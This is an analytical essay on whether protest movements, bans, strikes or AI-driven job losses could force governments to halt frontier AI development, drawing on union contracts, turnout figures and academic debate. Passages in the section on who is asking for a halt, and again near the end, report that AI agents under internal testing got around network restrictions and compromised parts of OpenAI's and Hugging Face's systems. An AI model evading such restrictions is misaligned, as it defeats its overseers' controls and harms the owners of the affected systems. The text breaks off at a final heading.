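# Can states be forced to stop AI? Protest, prohibition and the bargaining power of workers

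## What it means to force a state to stop a technology

The movement to stop AI is a loose set of campaign groups, most of them founded since 2023, that want governments or companies to halt the development of more capable AI systems, temporarily or permanently. Its members march and lobby for laws, and some hope to use strikes. Sceptics argue that the effort is hopeless because AI promises too much money and military advantage for any government to give it up willingly, and ordinary people have no way to force a government to do so. Some add that only a revolution would be enough.

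This reply contains three claims that need different evidence. Whether protest can halt AI depends on whether objectors have the power to impose consequences that a government would rather avoid. Whether law can halt AI depends on enforcement, which could fail even if every minister wanted a halt, because developers might hide the work or move it abroad. The claim about revolution is the hardest to establish. Its defenders have to show that no existing state would yield, and that the new state would want to stop and could do so while foreign rivals kept building. In practice, one claim can also hold without the others. A government frightened by an accident might pass a ban without any street protests, and a movement might win a ban that then fails.

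Campaigners and reporters often use the various words for stopping AI interchangeably. Here, a halt means any end to the development of more capable AI systems, whether temporary or permanent. It need not involve a law. Stop the AI Race, a group that protests in San Francisco, asks the heads of the leading labs to pause together voluntarily. A ban is a law that forbids developing or using a technology and carries penalties. Examples include the national bans of the late 1970s on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. A moratorium is a ban with an end date or a condition for lifting it. The protest group PauseAI wants one on advanced AI until verifiable safety protocols and democratic controls are in place, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Limits on use restrict where or how people may use a technology but not its development, so AI labs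 could still train larger models under them. Some 15,000 New York nurses who struck in early 2026 won limits of this kind as AI safeguards in their contracts, according to the Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026).

### Suleyman's case and Harrison's reply

The most general sceptical argument comes from history. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind, made it in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, and Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, restates it before disputing it. Suleyman argues that "proliferation is the default" for general-purpose technologies, which lead to further inventions and spread through the whole economy, as electricity did. He cites the Ottomans, who did without printing presses until 1727, Japan's shoguns, who kept foreigners out for nearly three centuries, and the Chinese emperors, who turned away British goods.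 All of them eventually gave way. He thinks modern attempts have gone little better. States violate the bans on chemical weapons, and he discounts nuclear weapons, the one possible exception, because they are so hard to build and because the world has come close to nuclear war anyway. In his view, rising nationalism, the open release of models and the size of the rewards all favour the spread of AI. He concludes that not building it is not an option, and that slowing down may not be one either.

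Harrison, who discloses having taken part in AI protests, has two replies. In the first, Harrison grants that technologies spread in the long run but asks how long that is: "A year, a decade, or 300 years?" For campaigners who want time to make AI safe, a delay as long as Japan's three centuries of seclusion would be a major success, and Harrison argues that even a short pause might be vital. The AI governance scholar Allan Dafoe, on whom Harrison draws, takes a similar view. He holds that military and economic competition selects technologies over the long run, but that social groups have considerable freedom to steer them in the meantime.

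Harrison also replies that general-purpose technologies are the wrong comparison, because how hard a technology is to restrain depends on who is building it and why people object. Individual tinkerers worked on electricity and the telephone, whereas a handful of multi-billion-dollar companies build frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time), amid rivalry between the United States and China. This seems right. A few companies are easier to regulate than many individual inventors, but they also have lobbyists and the support of governments that want them to win, which makes them harder to restrain. Harrison prefers comparisons such as nuclear weapons and genetically modified crops, and gives rough estimates of how much protest mattered in each, based on a few hours' research per case.

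Another gap in Suleyman's argument is that his older examples all involve a state shutting out something foreigners already had. They suggest that a country halting AI alone would eventually have to give in. They are weaker evidence about a halt covering every leading developer, because nobody would then have a more capable system to copy. Suleyman can answer that agreements on that scale are rare and imperfectly kept, as with chemical weapons. But that answer depends on the reliability of treaties rather than the nature of technology, and the record of treaties is more mixed.

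### Compelling and persuading

A movement can persuade a government by changing what it believes or wants, or compel it to act against its own preference by penalising it. Suppose a government expects a benefit B from letting AI development continue, including whatever it would lose by stopping, and expects harm H. It will carry on as long as B is larger than H. Persuasion means trying to change those estimates, for instance by bringing in scientists to argue that H is far higher than ministers think. A movement can instead compel the government, without changing either estimate, by adding a penalty P for continuing, such as a strike or the threat of losing an election. The government gives in when H + P is larger than B.

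C has to depend on whether the government passes a ban. The government has no reason to pass one if the movement would go on punishing it afterwards, and it has a reason to wait if the protests will end next week anyway.

Real cases mix the two. Sweden pursued nuclear weapons for years and formally gave up the programme in 1968. According to Harrison, the leadership had come to think that a small arsenal would deter little and that the money was better spent on the welfare state. Those are changes in B. But public opinion had also turned against the programme, and going ahead would have split the ruling Social Democrats, which is a C. Anyone who cites such a case as proof that protest can compel a state has to say how much C contributed to the decision.

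Rivalry complicates this further because part of B depends on what others do. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown on the ground that China would gain an advantage, while leaders of the companies building frontier AI have called for one so that regulation can catch up. To address this problem, Stop the AI Race demands that each major lab's chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier development if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*). Sloan joined the march because of that demand and admires its elegance. No lab would have to lose a race by pausing, so the demand needs much less force behind it than a demand to stop alone. But an executive who expects even one foreign lab to refuse can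 make the pledge without changing anything the lab does.

### Four steps to a halt

A movement that means to compel a state, and to have the result last, must do four things:

1. Mobilise people in large numbers, and keep them mobilised after the news has moved on.
2. Hold something that the government or the firms need, such as labour, votes or permission to build.
3. Outweigh the government's reasons to keep the technology, among them tax revenue, jobs and military strength.
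4. Make the ban hold, at home against evasion and abroad against leakage, meaning the movement of a restricted activity to places that still allow it.

A sceptic needs to show only that one of these is unachievable. If they were independent, even odds on each would give a movement about a 6 percent chance overall, but they are linked. A trigger event (an accident or revelation that quickly turns opinion against a technology) could bring out protesters, frighten ministers and make foreign governments readier to sign an agreement, all within a few weeks. If it also changed a government's mind, the movement would not need to force that government to act, though the ban would still have to hold.

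### Who is asking for a halt

Two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. By September 2026, according to Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, tens of thousands had signed up within days, after news of rogue AI agents hacking companies and warnings of a 10 percent chance of human extinction by the end of the decade. Harrison noted in 2023 that AI lacked a "warning shot" like the bombing of Hiroshima. There has now been at least a small one. In July 2026, according to Anadolu in *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore*, AI agents under internal testing got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

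The street protests are much smaller than the sign-up lists. PauseAI (2026) counted more than 300 people at a London march on 28 February, which it organised with the British group Pull the Plug and others. It called the march the largest protest specifically about AI up to then. The marchers wanted chief executives to publicly back a pause, as a first step towards binding international rules. On 21 November PauseAI marched again, from the BBC to Downing Street. Mills puts the turnout at around 1,000, while Anadolu and the Turkish news site Haberler, in *Londra'da yüzlerce eylemci yapay zeka düzenlemesi için Downing Sokağı'na yürüdü* (2026), report hundreds. One marcher told Anadolu he wanted an immediate moratorium on training the largest systems until people can do it safely.

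Hundreds more walked the same route on 5 December in the March Against the Machines, but not all of them supported a halt. Pull the Plug asks for democratic oversight and regulation in *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*. Royle (2026) reports in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* on a group of 35 who had come by coach from north Devon to oppose one planned data centre, and on speakers who discussed gentrification in east London and students' job prospects. Some placards, though, read "Stop AI before it stops us". The February march was similarly mixed. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, told the crowd that they disagreed about plenty but had all arrived at "slow down".

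In San Francisco, where protesters can walk from one leading lab to the next, turnout has risen and fallen. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reports dozens of protesters in March, and *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reports hundreds in July. On the morning of Thursday 17 September, about two dozen stood outside Dreamforce, a technology conference, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).

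| Date (2026) | Place | Main demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | London | Chief executives back a pause | More than 300 (PauseAI) |
| 21 March | San Francisco | Conditional pause by all labs | Dozens (Campbell) |
| 11 July | San Francisco | Conditional pause by all labs | Hundreds (Hunter) |
| 17 September | San Francisco | Stop the AI race | About two dozen (Torrez) |
| 21 November | London | Moratorium on advanced AI | Around 1,000 (Mills); hundreds (Haberler, Anadolu) |
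| 5 December | London | Democratic oversight, regulation | Hundreds (Royle, Mills) |

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told Foot that the group had grown exponentially. Using the higher count for November, London turnout doubled about every five months from February to November. If that continued, a march of a million people would come in early 2031, just after the decade in which campaigners fear the worst. If the November crowd was nearer 600, it would come in 2034. Two marches are weak evidence for a trend, and another trigger event could make the projection badly wrong. Location is also a problem, because the largest of these crowds gathered in London, where the government has some power over DeepMind but very little over OpenAI or Anthropic, whose headquarters are in San Francisco.

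### Why a majority is not yet leverage

Far more people are uneasy about AI than march against it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 US adults by the polling centre AP-NORC, taken from 24 to 28 September 2026. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent said too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders add that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. The president nonetheless gives China as his reason for pressing on, and so far he has been able to do so even though 67 percent of adults disapprove of how he handles AI.

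One explanation is that people who say AI is moving "too fast" do not necessarily want it stopped. Another September survey, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not to stop it, so a government could satisfy many of them with limits on use. Another explanation is that few people seem to vote on the issue. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about four in ten voters in the November midterm elections named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That leaves roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI.

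People who would vote on AI have no obvious party to reward. In Labow's figures, 23 percent trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trust the Republicans more, and 39 percent say neither can do a good job. A politician who ignores the majority therefore loses few votes to a rival, and C stays close to zero. Opposition has more effect where residents can take it to someone with the power to refuse. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that big majorities of voters in 2026 opposed building data centres in their own community. A town council can turn down a data centre, but no council votes on whether a company may train a larger model.

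## What strikes can win, and from whom

Workers can strike without waiting for an election, and a strike can hurt its target within hours. That makes striking the obvious way for the movement against AI to penalise those who ignore it, which it otherwise cannot do. Strikers have already won restrictions on AI or automation in hospitals, ports, film and television. But all of those strikes were against organisations that use the technology, and a halt requires stopping the companies that make it.

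### How withheld work becomes power

The American social scientists Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward concluded that people without money or office win things from those who have both through disruption. In an interview with Phenomenal World (2020), Piven calls society "a scheme of cooperation" in which nearly everyone has a part, in schools, health care and housing as well as in factories. Anyone with a part can refuse to play it. Piven told Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, that if maids and nannies stop work, some of the lawyers, accountants and managers who employ them cannot go to work either. On this view, people's power to disrupt depends on how many others rely on what they do, which may have little to do with what they earn.

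This explains how poor people can have power, but not why some groups of workers have so much more than others. Wright (2000), in *Working-Class Power, Capitalist-Class Interests, and Class Compromise*, distinguishes two sources of workers' power. Associational power comes from collective organisation, mainly in unions and parties. Structural power comes from workers' position in the economic system, so they can have it without belonging to any organisation.

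Silver's *Forces of Labor* (2003) further divides structural power into marketplace and workplace bargaining power. Workers have marketplace bargaining power when their skills are rare, when unemployment is low, or when they can live on other income. Workplace bargaining power depends on workers' position in production. Where the stages of production are tightly linked, a few workers can shut down an entire assembly line, and a railway strike can stop a corporation whose factories rely on parts arriving just in time.

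Workers' marketplace power and workplace power can move in opposite directions. The assembly line simplified industrial work, so employers could hire people with no experience, and marketplace power fell. It also brought in many unorganised workers whom the existing craft unions could not easily absorb. But workplace power rose, because a stoppage in one section now stopped the others. Silver adds that in poorer countries that depend on a few exports, small groups of dock or railway workers have been able to disrupt the whole economy.

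Screenwriters and dockworkers have different sources of bargaining power. Screenwriters have skills that few people share, but a studio can keep releasing finished films for months after they walk out. Individual dockworkers might be easier to replace, but ships start queuing as soon as a dock strike begins.

Silver also discusses Piven and Cloward's argument that workers' power depends partly on their belief that they have it, and that talk of globalisation did its worst damage by weakening that belief. Silver accepts that such beliefs partly reflect real changes in bargaining power but thinks they also have some effect of their own. The claim that nobody can stop AI might work in the same way. If enough workers accept it, they will not try, and their inaction will then look like evidence for it.

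### A bargaining example

Some arithmetic shows how these kinds of power affect what workers get. Suppose a firm earns 100 a day with its workers and *r* a day without them, perhaps by using managers or machines. The workers could get *s* a day elsewhere. By agreeing to work together, the two sides gain 100 − *r* − *s* compared with going their separate ways. If they split that gain equally, the workers' wage is

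*s* + (100 − *r* − *s*)/2.

The equal split is an assumption, and the shares would be unequal if one side were more patient or more desperate than the other. With *s* fixed at 10, the results are as follows.

| What the firm earns without the workers (*r*) | Wage | What the firm keeps |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | 65 | 35 |
| 20 | 45 | 55 |
| 70 | 20 | 80 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 |

If somebody invents a machine that raises *r* from 20 to 70, the firm has no reason to use it, since it would earn 30 a day less than it does with its workers. Nobody loses a job, but the mere option of using the machine cuts the wage by more than half, from 45 to 20, because the firm now has much less to fear from a strike. Each further increase of 1 in *r* lowers the wage by 0.5 until *r* reaches 90, when the workers get no more than they could elsewhere. Beyond that point the firm does better without them.

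Marketplace power mostly raises *s*. With *r* at 20, workers who could get 40 elsewhere would earn 60 instead of 45. Workplace power lowers *r*, sometimes below zero. The top row of the table is such a case, in which a firm loses money every day its ships or furnaces stand idle.

Associational power works by letting workers make a joint threat. Suppose a firm earns 100 with ten workers and would earn 95 with nine, and each worker could get 1 elsewhere. A worker who bargains alone splits a gain of 4 evenly with the firm and ends up with 3, so the ten get 30 in total. If all ten threaten to leave together, the firm faces a fall from 100 to 20, and the workers get 45 in total.

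A strike also can't win more than 100 − *r* a day, because above that the firm would rather do without the workers. This limit is 80 when *r* is 20 but only 30 when *r* is 70. A promise not to use some technology counts towards the limit like any other concession, so workers have the best chance of winning restrictions on a machine before it works well. But employers are reluctant to discuss the machine at that stage, as Hollywood's actors found.

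### Hollywood's writers and actors

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American screenwriters, went on strike on 2 May 2023. It initially demanded something close to a ban on AI in screenwriting. VICE's *The Hollywood Writers Strike Is Over and Yes Studios Can Use AI* reports that the guild wanted to stop studios from using AI to write or rewrite its members' material. The studios' bargaining body, the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), refused and offered annual meetings on advances in technology. The strike lasted 148 days, until 27 September.

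The writers won terms between those positions. Under the terms the WGA (2023) summarised for its members, AI-generated text does not count as literary or source material, so a studio cannot use it to reduce a writer's credit. Studios must tell writers when they give them AI-generated material, and cannot require them to use AI software. According to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a company that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay cannot pay only the fee for a rewrite, because the writer counts as the first one on the project. This removes much of the saving that would have made AI a threat to writers.

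Studios could still generate scripts with AI, and writers could use AI if the company agreed. The law firm Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA* notes that the terms apply to projects for which a producer hires a guild writer. On the training of AI models, the issue closest to a halt on AI, the guild won only the right to keep arguing that using its members' scripts is illegal.

Resnikoff, in *Contesting the Idea of Progress*, concludes that the writers gained only on credits and pay, although they had set out to reject language models completely. This is slightly harsh, since a writer can also refuse to use the software, but Resnikoff is right that the guild ended up far from its opening position. Resnikoff still regards that position as unusual, because most American unions since the mid-twentieth century have been too weak, or too impressed by the idea of progress, to treat new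 machines as something they could negotiate over.

The writers' next contract runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030. According to the WGA, it keeps the 2023 protections and requires a company to tell the guild in writing when it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but cannot refuse it. Members approved the contract by 4,282 votes to 456. Michele Mulroney, the guild's western president, said they had won it "in the face of industry contraction" (WGA, 2026), which in the terms of the example means that *s* had fallen. The guild put most of its effort into rescuing its health fund.

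The actors' union SAG-AFTRA struck for 118 days in 2023 and won its first AI protections, which require informed consent and payment. These mostly covered digital replicas, which are computer-generated copies of real performers. By 2026 actors also faced the prospect of synthetic performers, such as Tilly Norwood, which don't copy any particular person.

Before the talks, people in the industry expected the union to demand that any production using a synthetic performer pay the equivalent of an actor's wage into a fund. This "Tilly Tax" would have removed the wage savings from replacing actors. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that two studio sources called it a nonstarter because studios were not yet using such performers.

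The union settled for a procedure that applies from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), studios say they do not intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value", and they must notify the union and bargain before using one. They must also show that a digital replica of a real actor would not do as well. If a studio breaks these promises, the union can seek damages in arbitration that exceed what an actor would have earned.

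Nobody has defined "significant additional value". Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that the uncertainty itself deters studios, and that producers would have to allow about a month in the shooting schedule for bargaining and arbitration. That may well be enough to deter them while synthetic performers are a novelty. The deterrent would weaken if arbitrators began to side with the studios, since each such ruling would make the next case less uncertain. Members approved the deal with 91.42 percent of the vote on a turnout of 19.25 percent, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*.

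Under another of the actors' new terms, producers may not use a performer's digital replica during a strike if they need consent for that use and the performer could have refused to work. Video game performers won a similar term in the 2025 agreement that ended their own strike, and can now suspend their consent whenever they are on strike. GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA union members approve end of strike with game firms over AI* describes that agreement's rules on consent and disclosure. These terms keep *r* low, because without them a studio could keep using the replica of an actor who was on strike. They don't cover synthetic performers, whose work no actor can withhold.

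### The East Coast docks

In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), the dockworkers' union on the US East and Gulf Coasts, shut down container shipping there for three days. It was the union's first coastwide strike since 1977, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. The strikers returned to work with a promised raise of 62 percent over six years, which, according to Fortune's *Dockworkers approve 6-year contract* (2025), takes the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. Talks on automation, which the strike had left unsettled, broke down in November, and the two sides reached a deal only days before a second strike was due to start.

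The resulting contract, published by the employers' group USMX, contains two outright bans that last until it expires on 30 September 2030. Employers may not develop fully automated terminals or use fully automated container-handling equipment, where "fully automated" means "devoid of human interaction". They also may not use remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, the large cranes that load and unload vessels.

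Other new technology that affects jobs has to go through a procedure:

1. The employer notifies the union in writing before buying the equipment, and the local parties have 120 days to agree on staffing and protections for workers.
2. If they fail, a committee with equal numbers from each side has 30 days to resolve what remains.
3. If the committee fails too, the dispute goes to an arbitrator within another 30 days. The arbitrator rules within 30 days of the end of the hearing, and the ruling is final.

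The union can delay a machine by about seven months plus the length of a hearing, but it cannot veto it. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into a fund for local dockworkers. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may stop work.

This leaves employers a good deal of room. They can add yard cranes that workers operate remotely, provided there is at least one operator per machine while the terminal is serving both ships and trucks. At other times, staffing is negotiated locally. Labor Notes describes semi-automated cranes in Bayonne, New Jersey, that travel part of their path without human input, while workers use a video feed to lift and place the containers. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 such cranes to the 116 it already had. According to Fortune, the contract gives ports more leeway to modernise. Union members apparently did not object,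 since the International Longshoremen's Association (2025) reports that nearly 99 percent of those voting approved the contract.

The dockworkers obtained outright prohibitions with a three-day strike and the threat of another. Hollywood's writers had also sought prohibitions, but failed to get them in a strike of 148 days. The two groups' demands were too different to use the lengths of their strikes to measure the value of workplace power against that of scarce skills. Labor Notes says that employers want automated equipment partly to blunt the effect of future strikes.

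The prohibitions bind only the employers who signed them. On the West Coast, where a different union represents dockworkers, the contract forbids the union to interfere with the employers' right to adopt "labor-saving devices" (Pacific Maritime Association, *Technology Automation Fact Sheet*, 2025). At one terminal in Long Beach, California, driverless trucks and automated cranes have entirely replaced human operators, so shippers can already use a fully automated terminal in the United States.

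Dockworkers on both coasts have for decades accepted machines in exchange for payment. In 1960, as shipping containers cut the need for labour, the East Coast union negotiated a payment of $1 per ton, which employers still make. The West Coast union let shippers buy out dock jobs with generous retirement benefits. Resnikoff notes that a generation of lower-ranked dockworkers did not qualify for these benefits and had to do especially hard work.

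The 2024 strike also had unusually good political luck. Presidents can interrupt port strikes under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, and business groups urged Joe Biden to do so, but he refused. Donald Trump, then president-elect, met the union's leaders and publicly backed them against automation. Harold Daggett, the union's president, gave Trump "full credit" for the agreement. Strikers trying to halt AI could hardly expect the same help from Trump, who has resisted even a slowdown.

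### Why these are limits on use

A Hollywood contract restricts how studios may use AI, and a dock contract restricts how port employers may use cranes. In 2026, New York nurses won AI safeguards from hospitals. None of these employers develops frontier AI, so even if every studio gave up AI, the labs would only lose some customers.

The ceiling in the bargaining example helps explain why such strikes succeed. For a studio, promising to pay full rates for work on AI-written scripts is a small concession compared with months of lost production. A halt would require an AI lab to give up the product its future revenue depends on. Screenwriters cannot impose a loss of that size on a lab because the lab does not need them, at least once it has their scripts.

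The limits also expire in 2030, the writers' in May, the actors' in June and the dockworkers' in September. By then the machines will probably be much better, and all three unions will have to defend the limits again. Melissa Atkins, a labour lawyer quoted by Supply Chain Dive (2025), expects automation to remain a point of contention in every future negotiation on the docks. If *r* has risen by 2030, the unions will have to give up more of something else, such as pay, to keep the same restrictions.

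Wright's work gives some reason to doubt that stronger unions could turn limits like these into a halt. He argues that employers do best when workers are completely disorganised, worse as unions gain strength, and better again once unions pass some threshold, partly because workers with secure jobs are more willing to accept new technology. The dockworkers' container payments fit this pattern. Proposals to give workers more power over AI often aim to share its gains. *Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes that employers consult or even negotiate with staff before introducing AI, and that workers sit on company boards, so that the gains are spread more fairly. This assumes that there will be gains to spread, and an employee who shares in them has less reason to want a halt.

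Workers could instead strike against the government. In 1995, French rail and other public-sector workers forced the government to drop planned changes to their pensions by striking for about three weeks. But they were defending their own retirement, and the government could concede by leaving things as they were. Strikers against AI would be demanding a new prohibition on behalf of everyone, and many would be risking pay over something that had not yet affected their jobs. Large job losses might change that, but they would also lower *s* by increasing the number of people looking for work.

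The law also limits whom workers can strike against. Since 1947 American law has barred most unions from striking to pressure a company other than their members' employer. British law protects a union from claims for damages only when its members are in dispute with their own employer and the dispute is mainly about jobs and conditions. Dockworkers who refused to unload chips bound for an AI lab would therefore risk heavy penalties in either country. Unions have sometimes defied such laws, but to do so over AI they would have to care about it more than most now seem to.

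### Who could stop the making of AI

Frontier AI depends on workers, and some of them have a great deal of structural power. Builders put up the data centres, power workers supply the electricity, chip workers make the processors, and researchers design and train the models. If one of these groups refused to work, AI would slow for as long as the refusal lasted, even if the employer conceded nothing.

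Construction workers have the best precedent. In the early 1970s the New South Wales branch of the Builders Labourers' Federation, an Australian union, refused to work on more than 40 projects in and around Sydney because residents objected to the loss of parks, old buildings or cheap housing. These "green bans" saved much of The Rocks, the city's oldest district. The workers gave up paid work for a public cause, and developers could not easily build without them. The bans ended after the union's national leadership took over the branch. Nothing comparable has happened over AI, and American building unions have mostly welcomed data centres as a source of jobs. A construction strike would delay only future capacity, and labs could keep training models in their existing data centres.

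Power workers could in principle cut the supply to data centres, but data centres have backup generators, and some have their own power plants. A strike that also cut off homes and hospitals would quickly turn the public against the strikers and give the government an excuse to intervene. Workers might avoid this by disconnecting only data centres, but grid operators, engineers and their managers would all have to cooperate. There is no well-known case of power workers attempting this because they feared AI.

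Chip workers may have the strongest position. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI processors, largely in Taiwan, and the Dutch firm ASML alone supplies the machines that print their finest features. Silver's account of workplace power fits this supply chain, since a long stoppage at either company would delay every leading lab. But the labs would keep the chips they already own, so a stoppage would limit their growth before it stopped their work.

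Chip workers have shown little sign of using this power against AI. In July 2024 the largest union at Samsung Electronics, which makes memory chips for AI among other things, called an open-ended strike over pay and leave. Samsung said production continued without disruption, and the strikers went back within weeks without a deal. They wanted a larger share of the company's earnings, which the AI boom increases. Automated chip factories can also run for some time with few people, which keeps *r* high in the short run.

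That leaves the researchers and engineers at the AI companies. They are few, their skills are scarce, and a rival would hire most of them right away, so they have a high *s* and their employer has a low *r*. They also know more than anyone else about what they are building. There is good evidence that they can force their employers to change course.

Protest by Google employees changed what their company did for a few years but did not stop the military work they opposed. In 2018 some 4,000 of them signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published a promise not to develop AI for weapons. But the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors, and in 2025 Google dropped the promise.

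OpenAI's staff showed even more power in November 2023, after the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. They had no union, yet Altman was back within days. But they were reversing a decision by a board whose legal duty was to put OpenAI's mission of safe and beneficial AI ahead of profit, and many of them stood to make a lot of money from a pending sale of their shares. If they had gone to Microsoft, they would have continued the same research there.

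A high *s* therefore both helps and hinders anyone who wants a halt. It lets researchers threaten their employer at little personal risk, but only because other companies want them to do the same work. Those who object most strongly tend to resign, leaving behind colleagues who object less. To avoid this, researchers could copy the demand that Stop the AI Race makes of chief executives, and pledge to stop work once a set share of staff at every leading lab had signed the same pledge, so that nobody would have to give up a job alone. The pledge would need signatures in China as well as in California, and employees in China would run much greater risks by organising.

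Rivalry between states could give AI researchers more bargaining power. Silver argues that workers gained bargaining power over their governments in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries because rival empires needed them in factories and at the front. A government that believes it is in an AI race similarly needs its researchers. But those earlier workers mostly won wider rights as citizens and employees, which governments granted to secure their loyalty. A government that feared losing its AI researchers might well offer them money, status or a say in how it used their systems, while continuing the race.

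The researchers' power may also be temporary. AI companies are trying to build systems that can do AI research, and each advance increases how much work a lab could do during a walkout. Like the idle machine in the example, such a system could weaken the researchers' threat to strike even if they all still had jobs.

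## Whether job losses from AI could force a ban

Strikers have so far won limits on AI's use, and few workers have lost enough to AI to risk their pay trying to stop it. Mass job losses could give millions of people a reason to fight AI that the present movement cannot give them. But workers whom AI can replace also have less bargaining power when they strike. Whether unemployment could force a ban depends largely on whether workers gain that reason to fight before they lose their bargaining power.

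### From lost jobs to a ban on research

In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred (2025) make the fullest case that job losses from AI could force a ban. They argue that if AI takes over tasks in many sectors within a short time, displaced workers will need months to find new jobs, and longer if they have to retrain. Some won't retrain at all, because they expect AI to take the next job before they are ready for it. Sterri and Skjelbred call this "anticipatory helplessness" and expect it to add to widespread anger, like that of the Luddites in the early nineteenth century.

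That anger would bring in people whom AI safety campaigners rarely reach. Unions are the most obvious group, but small businesses and employers' organisations might join if AI threatened them too. Sterri and Skjelbred also think labour movements can coordinate across borders better than a small elite of safety researchers can. Unions in many countries would demand that their governments sign and enforce a global ban on frontier research. By the time the crisis was undeniable, there might be broad support for freezing AI before it could threaten more jobs. The freeze would also protect humanity from more powerful systems, even if most of its supporters cared only about work.

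The weakest part of this argument is the move from lost jobs to a ban on research. Such a ban would stop developers from building better models, but companies could go on using the models that caused the crisis. Someone who has lost a job to an existing model has more reason to demand limits on its use than a ban on research. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that a ban on deployment alone would be dangerous, because investors could keep funding research while they worked to overturn the ban. If they succeeded, much more powerful systems would arrive all at once. This gives safety campaigners a good reason to prefer a ban on research, but it may not persuade workers who have been laid off.

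### Why the shock has to be fast

Sterri and Skjelbred think the plan would fail if jobs disappeared slowly. New kinds of work would have time to appear, and governments could calm each group with small concessions. People who lost their jobs one at a time might also blame themselves for not learning new skills, and never see that they had a common cause.

If only a fast shock can produce the movement, then anything that softens the shock hinders the movement. They give labour protections, taxes on AI deployment and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) as examples. They suggest that campaigners might have to oppose these measures in the short run and support faster automation. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They thought speeding up adoption might be the right strategy for a long time, because businesses had been slow to adopt AI.

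They concede that this is "at the very least, ethically dubious". But they argue that society already accepts this kind of harm when it lets firms replace workers with machines, provided the firms give due notice, because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run. However, a firm that automates wants cheaper production and harms its workers as a side effect, whereas a campaigner who hastens layoffs to make people angry wants the harm itself. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, similarly objects that a regulator who leaves safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident treats the victims as a mere means to help others.

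Sterri and Skjelbred also list several practical dangers. Unemployed specialists might misuse AI to commit atrocities. Voters might turn to authoritarian leaders, who would be less likely to cooperate on a global ban, and rising tension between states could make nuclear war more likely. The plan also needs some secrecy, because one group of safety campaigners would have to speed up automation while another organised workers against it, and the workers would be unlikely to trust the organisers if they found out. Publishing the idea in a journal has probably made this secrecy harder to keep.

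None of this affects the prediction that a fast shock would produce a powerful movement. Unions could prepare for one without helping to cause it.

### Accidents as the alternative

Sterri and Skjelbred were responding to *AI Survival Stories*, in which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest that campaigners for a ban should be ready to make use of AI accidents. An accident could convince people that AI is dangerous and give rival governments something obvious to agree on, such as a ban on the capability that caused it. To have this effect, the accident would have to be large, but not so large that it destroyed society. AI would also have to be the clear cause, and there could be no easy technical fix.

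The July 2026 breach at OpenAI and Hugging Face meets only one of these conditions. AI clearly caused it, but the damage was limited, and better network restrictions looked like a plausible fix. Governments did not respond by banning frontier AI.

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that accidents will force a ban. The most dangerous systems might behave well until they are too powerful to stop, giving no warning. Mass unemployment is also harder to dismiss as a glitch than a malfunction is, which is an advantage of their proposal.

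Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing accidents, only putting more effort into turning an accident into policy. They also say they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation, except perhaps New Jersey's law against drivers pumping their own petrol. Even that example is doubtful, because the law dates from 1949 and owes much to station owners who wanted to shut out a cheaper self-service rival. They add that fast automation could make a ban harder to pass, since giving up AI would be painful once the economy relied on it. They are unsure how to weigh this against the extra public support for a ban.

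Sterri and Skjelbred's most serious doubt is that discontented workers in the United States have little influence on Chinese policy, and that a country that bans AI while others keep it will grow more slowly than they do. Their argument therefore requires job losses to hit many countries at about the same time. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives reasons to expect that they won't. The European Union's stronger social protection may absorb much of the damage, and the Chinese Communist Party can control both how companies deploy AI and what people say about it. China also forbids independent unions, so American and European unions would have none to coordinate with there.

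### A short period of anger and power

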